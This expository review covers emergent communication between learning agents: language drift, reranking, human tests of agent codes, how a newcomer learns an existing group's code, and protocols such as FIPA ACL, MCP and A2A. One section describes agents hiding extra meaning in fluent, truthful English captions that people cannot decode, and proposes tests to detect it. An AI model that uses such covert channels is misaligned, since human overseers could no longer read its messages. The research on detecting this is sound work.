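Training on task reward alone greatly improved the German score but halved the English score. Raising the weight α from 0.1 to 1 restored the English score and barely lowered the German score. Raising it to 5 added about one more point in English but lowered the German score by nearly three points. Keeping messages readable therefore doesn't always reduce task performance, but a badly chosen weight does. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English score at its starting level.

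It has to continue for as long as the agents train on reward. When Lu and colleagues stopped it partway and let ordinary training continue, the English quickly got worse while the German kept improving.

They also tried penalizing the agent's messages according to how far they departed from a language model's predictions. This did worse than task reward alone in both languages, mainly because the formula also rewarded varied output. Removing that part helped, but the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning.

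Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations. When they could see the French original, they preferred the output of seeded iterated learning to that of task reward alone 88 per cent of the time. They preferred it to the output of supervised self-play 63 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance (p = 0.15). They judged the quality of the text and did not have to act on it.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) report in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that supervised self-play can collapse late in training, and that seeded iterated learning makes an agent worse at predicting real human text. Their method, which combines the two, reduces both problems in the translation game.

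### Choosing among ready-made sentences

Another option is to keep the language model fixed and train only the choice of what to say. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman tested this in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), using pairs of cartoon scenes. The speaker had to describe one scene so that a listener could tell it from the other. A captioning model, which saw only the target scene, wrote 20 candidate captions, and the speaker learned to pick one, a method called reranking.

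In the version that worked best with people, the speaker favours a caption s in proportion to

P(listener picks the target | s) × P(s | target)

The speaker scores each caption by multiplying its estimate of how the listener will react by the probability that the captioning model would write the caption. Suppose the model gives "Mike has a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is holding a ball" a probability of 0.4. If Mike has a hat in both scenes, the listener can only guess between them, so the first caption scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If only the target scene shows Jenny with a ball, the second caption might score 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, so the speaker chooses it.

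The researchers collected 400 human judgements for each speaker on a difficult set of scenes, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Code invented from nothing | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model without task training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model retrained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
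| Reward plus human captions, λ = 0.1 | 94% | 71% |
| Reward plus human captions, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking | 83% | 86% |
| Human captions picked to differ from those of the other scene | 73% | 87% |

The speaker that did best with its own partner was useless to people. The usual recipe, training on reward and captions together, raised success with the partner to 90 per cent or more, but people understood these speakers less well than the plain captioning model, which had not been trained on the task. Giving the language term ten times the weight didn't help. The reranker did better with people than the plain model did, and almost as well as human captions picked to tell the scenes apart.

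Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish several kinds of drift. In structural drift, the grammar breaks down, as when one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect this because it assigns such a sentence a very low probability. In semantic drift, the sentence may be grammatical but the words no longer fit the picture, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. Detecting this requires a model that receives the picture as well as the sentence.

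Reranking largely avoids structural drift because reward never changes the model that generates the sentences. But the speaker can only choose from the sentences that model generates. Lazaridou and colleagues warn that a general language model, which is less closely tied to the picture, might not produce a suitable one.

### Using language models as examples

People can't easily supply a message for every situation in a long team task. In LangGround, a method from Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, language models such as GPT-4 play the task first, through a text description of it. The researchers record what each model observed, what it did and what it wrote to its teammates. Smaller agents then learn the task by reinforcement, with an extra loss for each message:

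1 − cos(c, D(o, a))

Here c is the agent's message, a list of numbers. D(o, a) is the numerical form of what a language model wrote when it saw observation o and took action a. The loss is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. If the recordings contain no matching situation, D is a list of zeros and gives no guidance.

Li and colleagues report that the extra loss did not reduce task performance, and that agents took less time to learn to communicate and could work with unfamiliar teammates. To show a message to a person, the system finds the recorded sentence whose numbers are closest to the message's. This lookup always returns a sentence, even if no recorded sentence expresses what the agent's message means, so fluent output doesn't prove the translation is right.

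Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to send actual words. Their loss has four weighted parts:

L = β₁L_policy + β₂L_value + β₃L_caption + β₄L_match

The policy term trains the agent to act, the value term to estimate future reward, the caption term to describe what it sees, and the matching term to connect descriptions with observations. Training adjusts the weights so that all four parts improve at a similar rate.

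These agents outperformed three kinds of agent with learned numerical messages in all five tasks, including one kind modelled on LangGround. The researchers then combined agents from up to four training runs in one team in a predator-prey game. The performance of the LangGround-style agents fell about as much as that of agents with no link to human language, while the performance of the agents that sent words fell only moderately. Pulling numerical messages towards English apparently still lets each team develop its own habits. However, Toquebiau and colleagues tested their own version of LangGround, and Li and colleagues' original might have done better.

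To get agents to communicate in words, the designers had to write rules that turn any observation into a correct description, such as the direction of the prey, and decide in advance what was worth mentioning. Agents that sent these rule-written descriptions directly did about as well as those that wrote their own, so a designer who has such rules could skip learned messages. Learning the language was still useful, since agents that trained on descriptions hunted better even when they couldn't communicate.

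Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, try to make messages both short and readable. Their method compresses observations into discrete symbols, aligns the symbols with human concepts using text from a language model, and adds a term that keeps the symbols consistent between agents. They describe a three-way conflict between task performance, message efficiency and readability.

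### Can people decode the messages?

Tests with people can measure whether a person can decode an agent's message, whether the agent understands a person, or whether the team does better. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others. For example, a driver might decode every warning correctly but too slowly to brake.

Lazaridou and colleagues' human judgements measured decoding of English. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, tested whether people could decode symbols that agents had invented. Usually a network treats all its symbols as equally different from one another. Tucker and colleagues instead gave each symbol a position in a space and let training move it:

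t = d × T

Each row of the table T is the position of one symbol, d selects a row, and t is the message. Random noise shifted messages slightly, so symbols close together were easy to confuse. The reward was 1 for the right kind of picture, 0.75 for mistaking one animal for another or one vehicle for another, and 0 for confusing an animal with a vehicle. This encouraged the agents to put symbols for similar things close together.

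Online workers saw a map with eight labelled symbols and one unlabelled red dot, then chose which of two pictures, one of an animal and one of a vehicle, the dot most likely stood for. Across 2,093 valid answers from 253 workers, they were right 70 per cent of the time with the agents' maps and 66 per cent with a map based on a language model's representation of the words. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073).

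Maps from four of the five trained models gave scores of 70 to 79 per cent. Maps from the fifth lowered the average because they gave 49 per cent, the same as guessing. That model had trained poorly and had not separated animals from vehicles.

The task was also easier than reading a message in use. The eight labels were in English, and people only had to judge whether the dot was closer to the animals or the vehicles. They could succeed without being able to tell a symbol for "horse" from one for "deer".

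### Do agents understand people?

Tucker and colleagues also tested communication from people to agents. They asked 51 online workers to describe small photographs, and a language model converted the descriptions into points in the agents' message space. A listener then had to choose between two pictures. The agents had seen only 100 examples linking pictures to words.

| Source of the message | Familiar kinds of picture | New kinds of picture |
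|---|---|---|
| The agent's own training partner | 93% | 66% |
| A person's description | 70% | 56% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Agents whose symbols had no positions in a shared space could not accept new descriptions. Agents that sent unrestricted lists of numbers did about as well as those with positioned symbols, scoring 73 per cent on familiar pictures and 53 per cent on new ones. The test may understate what the agents could do, because each description had been written for another picture of the same kind and a detail such as "white" could be wrong.

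Toquebiau and colleagues ran a simpler check without human participants. They placed an agent in an empty arena and gave it the words for prey in a given direction. The agent usually became more likely to move that way. The effect of "west" was unclear because the agent already tended to go left without a message.

In *Cognitive Multi-Agent Search and Rescue*, a 2026 study of simulated rescue teams, agents with a link to human language adapted to 70 to 72 per cent of natural-language mission updates, compared with about 50 per cent for agents without one. This kind of test shows that agents respond to instructions, but not whether people can follow the agents' messages to one another.

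### Does the team do better?

Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, teamed people with trained agents. In one game, a lost child sends a symbol for its location, and a parent with limited vision has up to 20 steps to find the child. The screen showed the playing grid beside a map of numbered symbols. Each person played 20 rounds as the parent and 20 as the child, with an agent in the other role. As the child, the person chose one symbol per round and then watched a replay of the agent's search.

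The researchers recruited 106 people and kept the results of 76. Nobody told the participants what the symbols meant. For half of them, symbols close together on the map tended to stand for places close together on the grid. The others saw the same map with the meanings shuffled, so its layout gave no clue to what the symbols meant.

Teams took 12.74 steps on average with the meaningful layout and 13.64 with the shuffled one (p = 0.017). The meaningful layout helped mainly when the person played the child, who sends the messages. Those teams took 13.09 steps with it and 14.54 with the shuffled layout, while teams with a human parent showed no significant difference. Karten and colleagues suggest that a human parent keeps exploring after a misleading symbol, while an agent in that role tends to follow it.

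People chose faster as the rounds went on, but the researchers saw no direct improvement in the team's results. The meaningful layout helped, but 20 rounds in a role were not enough to show that people had mastered the code.

A second game tested whether agents can communicate too much. Each person drove one car through a junction while agents drove five to nine others, and no driver could see the other cars. During training, the agents lost reward if they departed from a set message budget, so they learned when to stay silent. The researchers recruited 142 people, kept 126 and divided them into three groups.

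| How often agents could send messages | Human driver crossed safely | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 74.6% | 1.12 seconds |
| Half the time | 80.1% | 0.98 seconds |
| 30 per cent of the time | 79.1% | 1.16 seconds |

People did better with fewer messages (p = 0.026). In tests with agents alone, success had fallen slightly as the message budget shrank, from 95.9 per cent to 94.7 and then 93.1. A budget chosen from those tests could therefore be wrong for a team that includes people. People reacted fastest with the middle budget, and Karten and colleagues suggest that frequent messages overload them while very rare ones are hard to remember.

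But the drivers in this game never saw the agents' symbols. Software turned incoming messages into warning triangles on the road and handled the drivers' outgoing messages. The result is about how much information people can use, and it leaves open whether they could learn the agents' code.

### Building a language with a person

In all these tests, the agents had finished training before they met a person. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) let people and a language model change a language together. Of the 45 people they recruited, 30 played in human pairs and 15 each played with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3. These 15 believed that their partner was human. An earlier experiment had already tested pairs of models.

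The language described 27 pictures that varied in shape, colour and number. It began with unrelated made-up words such as "watopo" and "pikuku". Participants learned words for 15 pictures, then played four rounds of 30 turns, alternating as speaker and listener. The speaker typed a word, and the listener picked the picture from four options. Afterwards, they named all 27 pictures, including the 12 they had not learned. The session took about 70 minutes.

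The model's network didn't change during the game. Its prompt contained a list of pictures and words, which the software updated whenever the model produced a new word. The prompt also recorded whether the last exchange about each picture had succeeded.

Pairs of people, pairs of language models, and mixed pairs all developed languages they could use reliably. The model pairs' languages had less variation, and these pairs were more likely to reuse one word for different pictures. The mixed pairs' languages were closer to those of the human pairs, which suggests that the model adapted to its partner's preferences. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that success in communicating with people could be a useful signal for training language models.

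Because the players took turns, a mixed pair succeeded only if the person could decode the model's messages and the model could understand the person's. Unlike most agents with learned codes, the model can adapt without retraining. The language only had to cover 27 simple pictures, though. Each pair also needed a whole session to build it, and a person who meets an unfamiliar robot in an emergency won't have that much time.

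### When English carries a private meaning

The GlossoGen agents' codes were easy to notice because "@D8fB" doesn't look like English. But a code can also be made of ordinary sentences, from which the partner draws a different conclusion than a person would. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift.

In one clear case from the cartoon game, a speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the speaker's training partner picked the right one. The two agents had apparently given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the target picture was darker.

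In one experiment, the speaker could choose only from human-written captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. The agents could still communicate through which caption the speaker chose, regardless of what it said. Choosing one of five captions can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits, and identifying one of two pictures takes only 1 bit. The agents could therefore succeed every time even if every caption fitted both pictures.

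| What the speaker and listener could adjust through reward | Success with the training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Also both agents' vision networks | 96% | 88% |

When reward could change more of the two systems, the partners did better with each other but worse with people. People had written all the captions, so checking grammar and accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

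Comparing the partner's success with people's can reveal a private code, but it can also miss one. In the first row, people did better than the partner, probably because they understand English better, and that advantage could hide a private code. A more sensitive test would use only messages that fit both pictures equally well. A partner that relies on the ordinary meaning should be right half the time on these, so a much higher score would show that the messages carry an extra meaning. Testers could also reword each message without changing its meaning. This should make little difference to people, but a partner that depends on particular wording would do worse.

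Testing with people throughout training is expensive, so researchers often use a substitute. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions and then froze it. Its success with different speakers predicted people's success well. When the same listener provided the reward, its scores became a less reliable predictor for some speakers. One speaker trained on reward and captions scored 80 per cent with the frozen listener and 68 per cent with people, while the reranker from the worked example scored 88 per cent with the listener and 87 per cent with people. A speaker can learn the weaknesses of a listener that never changes, so the final test should use a listener that had no part in training.

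## Learning the language of an existing group

Designers can make a code readable only while they are training the agents that use it. If a fleet of robots already works well with its own code, its owner may not want to retrain every robot to suit a new machine. The new machine then has to learn the fleet's code, possibly from recordings of the fleet at work.

### The joiner's problem

Cope and McBurney call this the Cooperative Language Acquisition Problem, or CLAP. A group of agents, the target community, already communicates well enough to do a task together. The designer of a new agent, the joiner, gets a simulator of the task and a set of records from the community. Each record has four parts:

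(oˢ, m, oʳ, aʳ)

Here oˢ is what the sender observed, m is the message, oʳ is what the receiver observed and aʳ is the action the receiver took. The joiner has to replace one member, k. If Π⁻ᵏ is the rest of the community and R is the team's expected total reward, the designer looks for the policy π that maximises

R({π} ∪ Π⁻ᵏ)

The joiner's performance counts from its first episode with the community, so it must do all its learning beforehand. Cope and McBurney rule out practice with the real team because a learner's mistakes could disrupt the team's work.

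This asks less than zero-shot coordination, because the joiner has data about its partners. With five meanings, a stranger understands one message in five on average. But each record that shows what the sender saw also shows what one symbol means, and after four different meanings the fifth follows by elimination. If the meanings are equally common, that takes on average

5/5 + 5/4 + 5/3 + 5/2 ≈ 6.4

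records.

Learning an existing group's language is also closer to many real situations. Cope and McBurney give the example of someone injured on a London street. The passers-by who stop to help have never worked together, but they don't have to invent a way to communicate, because they all speak English.

### What the joiner can learn alone

An agent joining an existing group needs to know the group's code and be able to do the task. It has to learn the code from records of the group, but it can learn skills such as steering or navigation in a simulator.

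Cope and McBurney measure the two kinds of skill by disabling each in turn. To measure communication, they block the messages and see how far the team's reward falls. To measure skill in the environment, they hide each agent's private observations from the part of its network that chooses actions, but not from the part that writes messages, so its partners get the same information as before. Any fall in reward must then come from the agent being unable to act on what only it can see.

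In the second test, only a fall in reward is informative. If the reward doesn't fall, the agents may still have plenty of skill, because they may rely on information that everyone can see. The reward also wouldn't fall for an agent that just follows orders.

### Copying the community

The simpler solution is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to do what the recorded agent did. The designer uses the records in which agent k was the sender to train the joiner to choose a message after each observation, and the records in which agent k was the receiver to train it to choose an action given an observation and a message.

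The weakness of this method is that skilled agents rarely get into trouble, so the records don't show how to get out of it. A joiner that makes a small mistake may end up in a situation the records don't cover. It is then likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen.

### Practising first, then translating

The other solution, Emergent Communication pretraining and Translation Learning (ECTL), has three steps:

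1. Train a practice community from scratch in the simulator. It learns the task and invents a code of its own.
2. Take the practice agent that corresponds to the member who will be replaced.
3. Use the records to train two translators, one for sending and one for receiving.

Suppose the target community sends x for a ball and y for a cube, while the practice community sends 1 for a ball and 0 for a cube. In one record, a sender saw a ball and sent x. The practice agent would have sent 1 for the ball. The sending translator therefore learns to turn 1 into x, and the receiving translator learns to turn x into 1.

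Let πᶜ be the part of the practice agent that writes messages and πᵉ the part that acts. With translators τˢ and τʳ, the finished joiner behaves as follows:

message sent = τˢ(o, πᶜ(o))

action taken = πᵉ(o, τʳ(o, m))

Both translators also take the joiner's current observation, o, as input, so they can do more than a fixed dictionary. The sending translator can even express a distinction that the practice code lacks, if the distinction is visible in o. The receiving translator is more limited because it can only output messages in the practice code. If the practice community never needed to tell two situations apart, the joiner may not be able to act on a message that distinguishes them.

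The two translators need not be inverses of each other. This matters for the pairs in *Successful Misunderstandings* whose members gave the same signal opposite meanings. A third agent had trouble joining these pairs, but an agent that replaces one member only has to send signals and respond to them as that member did.

### Scarce and one-sided records

Cope and McBurney tested both methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, three agents move around a five-by-five grid, each looking for its own goal. An agent can't see its own goal until it is within one square, but it can always see roughly where another agent's goal is. With records from 100 episodes, both kinds of joiner did as well as the member they replaced.

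The agents in this task start anywhere on the grid, so the records cover every position. Cope and McBurney made the records one-sided by keeping only those in which the target agent was in the first two columns. The cloned joiner then did much worse, but the translating joiner did as well as before, because it had already learned to move around the whole grid and needed the records only to learn the code.

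In the second task, two agents steer vehicles towards one of eight possible goals, and each knows only the other's goal. In an open field, translation did clearly better than cloning with few recorded episodes, but cloning overtook it as the number grew towards 1,000. In another version, agents lose a large amount of reward for entering a pit in the centre, and trained teams steer around it. Cloning did much worse there, even with 1,000 episodes, while the pit made little difference to translation.

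The translators had one advantage in these tests. According to the appendix of Cope and McBurney's preprint, the trained teams took turns as target and practice community. The two communities therefore had the same network design and learning method, and probably divided the task into similar situations. When Chauhan and Bera tried to relabel symbols between separately trained pairs, they recovered little of the lost score. Translators that receive the observation might do better, but nobody has tested them on communities that differ in design.

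### Records from a person

Cope and McBurney also tried to build a joiner from human data. A user controlled both vehicles, one with each hand, and could see both goals. The game ran at two frames per second to make this possible. The user played 70 episodes, and swapping the roles of the two vehicles doubled the data to 140.

Since one person drove both vehicles, there were no messages to record. Cope and McBurney made them up by assuming each vehicle was following the other's orders. If a vehicle turned clockwise, they recorded its partner as sending "Turn Clockwise". The other two messages were "Turn Anti-Clockwise" and "Accelerate".

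They then played the game themselves, with a hidden goal and instructions from a translating joiner, a cloned joiner or a program that sent random messages. The software switched between the three at random without telling the player which one was in use. It changed the message only every half second, because rapid flickering would otherwise have revealed the random program. The player reached the goal sooner with the translating joiner, while the cloned joiner helped no more than random messages.

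This shows that a translator can turn an invented code into instructions a person can follow, but it is weak evidence about human language. The vocabulary had only three messages, the researchers assumed what each one meant, and the people who built the system also tested it. The test covered only messages from agent to person.

### When the records leave out what the agents saw

A complete record includes what the sender saw, which an outside observer often can't know. Boldt and Mortensen describe a 2022 forerunner of CLAP in which a newcomer learns a code by watching other agents and inferring their intentions. Cope and McBurney (2025), in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, develop the idea for a learner that sees only the messages and the actions that follow. The learner also knows the rules of the task and assumes that the agents are rational, meaning they do whatever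 earns the most reward.

Suppose a sender knows which square of a five-by-five grid holds the goal and sends a symbol to a receiver, which walks there by a shortest route. The learner doesn't know where the receiver started. It sees the same symbol four times, followed by different moves:

| Moves after the symbol | What they rule out | Goals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | The two left-hand columns and the bottom row | 12 |
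| Left, up, up | The right-hand column and the two bottom rows | 6 |
| Left, left, down | The two right-hand columns and the top row | 2 |
| Down, down | The two top rows | 1 |

A rational receiver would not have gone right twice to reach a goal in the first two columns. Four partial observations are enough to infer that the goal is in the centre of the grid.

An existing group's language can be hard to learn because there can be many rational ways to behave. One receiver might always go up before it goes right, and another might do the reverse. One sender might say "Go up!" at each step, while another might name the square. Considering every possibility may take an impossible amount of computation, but a learner that considers only a few may leave out the right one.

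Cope and McBurney's algorithm learns to make these inferences in simulation. It first trains a policy that solves the task when given the full state, and a model that predicts the result of each move. A third network, the state decoder, estimates the goal from the message, and the receiver's starting square from the message and the moves. The algorithm simulates the game from these estimates and adjusts them until the policy would have chosen the recorded moves. The decoder has to estimate the goal from the message alone, because otherwise it could presumably account for each episode using the moves, without learning what any message means.

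The decoder found the right square for 12 of the 25 goals, was one square off for another 12, and was two squares off for the last. Random guessing would find one in 25, so the decoder had clearly learned something about the code. But a joiner that goes to the wrong square about half the time is a poor replacement.

The conditions were also favourable, because the recorded agents followed the same policy that the decoder used to interpret them and each goal had one fixed message. Training used about ten million episodes (512 new ones at each of 20,000 steps), compared with 100 for the joiners on the grid. So the method needs less from each record but, at least in this form, far more records. It also recovers only the hidden information, and someone would still have to build a joiner from it.

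### Translating a code without a single example

An observer may have only the messages. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, trained a system to translate such messages into English. It learned from a collection of agents' messages and a separate collection of English captions, without information about which caption went with which message. The agents played the photograph game with ten candidates, using messages of six symbols from an alphabet of 64.

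The system starts as a language model trained on English and then also trains on the agents' messages. Two exercises connect the languages. In one, the system repairs scrambled sentences, which teaches it what each language normally looks like. In the other, called back-translation, it turns a message into rough English and then learns to recover the original message from that English. It does the same starting from English. A translation that loses the content makes the original hard to recover, so training favours translations that preserve the content.

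Levy and colleagues varied how they chose the wrong photographs in the game. The table gives the agents' own success, the BLEU score against the closest of five human captions, and a score from CLIP, a network that rates how well a text fits an image.

| Wrong photographs | Agents' success | BLEU | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the target, such as other giraffes | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
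| Same broad group, such as other animals | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The same system scored only 5.65 BLEU on Chinese captions, though it had fewer captions to learn from. The best translations came from the game with one wrong photograph from each of nine other categories. Levy and colleagues suggest that this game leads agents to signal the kind of object, which captions also mention. Telling one giraffe from another, by contrast, may depend on the camera angle or background.

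The translations often got the main subject right but added things that weren't in the photograph, such as "and a mouse" at the end of one. Human captions scored 0.29 with CLIP, so the translations closed 18 to 29 per cent of the gap between untrained agents' messages and real captions. Untrained agents are also a weak comparison, since their messages carry almost no information to translate. Scoring each translation against captions of a different photograph would better show how much came from the message and how much from knowing what captions usually contain.

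When codes from different training runs were translated, translation quality on the same photographs was uncorrelated between runs. Levy and colleagues take this as a sign that each run had produced its own language. A translator trained for one community therefore must be retrained for another. For a newcomer, the important test would be whether the original receiver still picks the right photograph after a message is translated into English and back. Levy and colleagues propose this test as future work.

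### Keeping several codes

An agent that moves between communities has another problem, because learning a new code tends to erase the old one. Thomas, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-lingual agents through multi-headed neural networks*, gave each agent a separate set of final layers, or head, for every partner. The early layers, which process images, train only with the first partner, so learning to communicate with a new partner later changes only that partner's head.

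In the game, a sender and a receiver each see a handwritten digit, and the receiver has to give the sum. Four pairs trained for 75,000 episodes, trained with new partners for another 75,000, and then returned to their original partners. Ordinary agents had lost much of their old code by then, but the multi-headed agents had kept theirs. A new head with random weights was slow to learn the second code. Starting it as a copy of the first head solved this.

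The agent has to know who its partner is to choose the right head. The number of codes also grows quickly, because every pair in the experiment developed its own. Four senders and four receivers could end up with 16 codes, and a hundred of each with 10,000.

Members of a community can communicate well without all using the same code, in which case one head per community may not be enough. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained groups of ten agents to refer to objects and faces with single symbols. The table shows how often the agents succeeded and how often two of them would choose the same symbol for the same scene.

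| Group | Objects: success | Objects: same symbol | Faces: success | Faces: same symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents send and receive, and imitate each other | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| All agents send and receive, without imitation | 99.1% | 53.8% | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Half only send, half only receive | 97.9% | 1.6% | 88.5% | 13.8% |

In the groups with fixed roles, the receivers learned a separate code for each sender. A joiner who studied records of one sender would learn almost nothing about the other senders' codes, even though the group succeeded 98 per cent of the time with objects.

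Toquebiau and colleagues also added a newcomer to groups of 100 agents that described colours. The newcomer learned only to receive, by playing with the group and finding out the right answer after each mistake. It needed about 10,000 interactions to reach 95 per cent success with groups trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 with groups trained with the strongest imitation. A consistent code is easier to learn, but the newcomer still needs thousands of live attempts, which CLAP rules out.

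### What recordings cannot supply

Recordings also go out of date. In the *NeLLCom-X* (2024) simulations, an agent's language drifted in different directions depending on its partner. A joiner is a new partner, so its arrival may change the code it has just learned. With both cloning and translation, learning stops once the joiner enters the community. A language model might cope better, because weaker models picked up an existing GlossoGen code just by seeing it in use, and new messages could keep serving as examples.

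Some messages depend on things that the record leaves out. If a sender uses x to mean "the same as last time", records of single exchanges will show x with a different meaning each time, and a joiner will learn an average of those meanings. Cope and McBurney avoided this by using agents without memory. They also used small communities and complete, noise-free records, and they name both as limits of their work.

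The two solutions need different parts of the record. To learn to receive, a cloned joiner needs the receiver's action but not the sender's observation. A translating joiner needs the sender's observation instead, because the practice agent has to generate the message it would have sent in that situation. The practice agent must also be able to process that observation, which is difficult if the sender has a sensor that the joiner lacks.

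Unlike many adapters, neither method needs access to a network's internal states. But a car maker may be just as unwilling to share everything its cameras recorded. *RecBayes* (2025) presents a method for joining an established team without ever observing the full state of the environment or the teammates' actions, which would suit such cases better. The paper criticises earlier methods for relying on a training stage in which the newcomer can see everything.

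The most important messages may be the hardest to learn because they are rare. If a community sends a certain warning in one episode out of a thousand, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 100 recorded episodes won't include it, and a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 won't. A practice community can teach a joiner to handle an unfamiliar position, but not what an unfamiliar symbol means. Cope and McBurney's one-sided records lacked most positions on the grid, but probably none of the symbols. If the warning means that a vehicle is about to crash, nobody can safely stage that situation with the real community to find out which symbol it uses.

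## Common protocols for agents with different owners

If a group's owners published its communication code, a newcomer's designer could look up even the rare warnings that recordings leave out. A published standard, or protocol, lets agents communicate without joint training or shared recordings. But every designer has to interpret the standard the same way, and the agents' owners may still have different interests.

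### Defining messages by what agents believe

Researchers began writing such standards long before language models. Labrou and Finin's *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* describes the two main ones. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA funded in the early 1990s. Each message has a performative, which is a label for the kind of act it performs, such as asking or telling. To find out IBM's share price, an agent sends the performative "ask-one" with the content "PRICE IBM ?price". The reply is a "tell" with the content "PRICE IBM 114". Other fields name the language of the content and the ontology, which is the vocabulary it uses. KQML doesn't define what "PRICE" means, so both agents need the same ontology.

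The other standard, FIPA ACL, came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, whose members included British Telecom and Siemens. Its messages look almost the same, but it defines each act in formal logic. Agent i may inform agent j of a fact φ only if

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. The rest of the formula means that i doesn't believe j already has an opinion about φ, whether firm (Bif) or uncertain (Uif). The intended effect, Bⱼφ, is that j comes to believe φ, though the standard doesn't guarantee it.

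Nobody outside the agent can check this condition. Suppose a robot reports that a lift is broken. An observer can inspect the lift, but can't tell whether the robot believed what it reported. The robot may have no store of beliefs, only a sensor reading of 0.3 and a rule to send the message for any reading below 0.5. Its maker can say that this counts as a belief, and no test could prove otherwise. So when two companies' agents fail to work together, nobody can use the standard to determine which agent broke the rules.

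The definition also assumes that agents are sincere, but a seller's agent in a negotiation may not be. Taken literally, it forbids an agent from confirming a delivery time that both sides have just agreed on, because the other side already knows it.

In practice, programmers paid little attention to the logic. Labrou and Finin explain that it often had no efficient implementation, so programmers followed their own understanding of what each act meant. Even systems that used the same language often failed to work together because of small differences in how they named agents and processed messages.

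In *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, Pitt and Mamdani (1999) concluded that mental states were the wrong basis for defining messages and used rules of interaction instead. Labrou and Finin also saw promise in agreed sequences of messages, such as the steps of an auction, because outsiders can observe them. A standard can also define a message by the commitment it creates. If a quote commits the seller to a price for an hour, a buyer can test the commitment by accepting within the hour.

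### Three protocols for language-model agents

Agents that run on language models don't need a special ontology to discuss share prices, because they have learned the ordinary meanings of the words. Current protocols therefore specify how messages travel and what form they take, and rely on ordinary language for most of the meaning.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. To search a database, the agent's software sends the tool's name, "search", and an argument such as "otters". A schema lists the arguments the tool accepts and can also specify the form of the result. The language model still has to decide when to use the tool and how to interpret the result. In the current version, released on 28 July 2026, every request includes the protocol version and the sender's identity and capabilities, so a server can handle each request without storing anything about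 earlier ones.

Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it standardises four things:

- An agent card, published at a fixed web address, describes what an agent can do and how to reach it.
- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working", "input required", "completed" or "rejected".
- A message contains text, files, links or structured data.
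- An artifact is what the task produces.

Agents communicating through A2A don't see each other's models, memory, tools or plans. Suppose an AI travel agent asks another company's agent for a route to the airport that avoids tolls. A2A specifies how the request arrives and how the travel agent learns that the task is complete, but not whether "avoids tolls" still applies if the free road takes an hour longer. The status "completed" means only that the other agent has declared the task finished, so the route may still be wrong.

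Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025) covers exchanges between agents and between people and agents. It defines a message as content plus two labels for its format, for example "text" and "English". Every agent must accept English text. An agent that receives program code in a language it doesn't support should reply in text to say so. Systems in real use must encrypt their messages. The receiver decides how to interpret messages, except for control messages, which deal with matters such as policies and settings. Ecma International (2025) describes NLIP as an "envelope protocol", an apt term because NLIP specifies little about the content of messages.

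| Protocol | What it fixes | What it leaves to the agents |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Requests to tools, and the form of their inputs | When to use a tool and what its result means |
| A2A | Agent cards, task states, and the form of messages and results | What the task requires and whether the result is good |
| NLIP | Message fields, format labels, encryption, and support for English | The meaning of almost all content |

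MCP is the most widely used of the three. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, although automated systems may download the same kit many times. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 950 MCP servers in the directory for its Claude models.

A2A reached its first stable version in March 2026. In August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that also hosts MCP. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A, including direct competitors, and that Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to agents inside apps. But *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

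NLIP is newer. Ecma International published it in December 2025 with four companion standards and a technical report, and still listed the first edition in August 2026.

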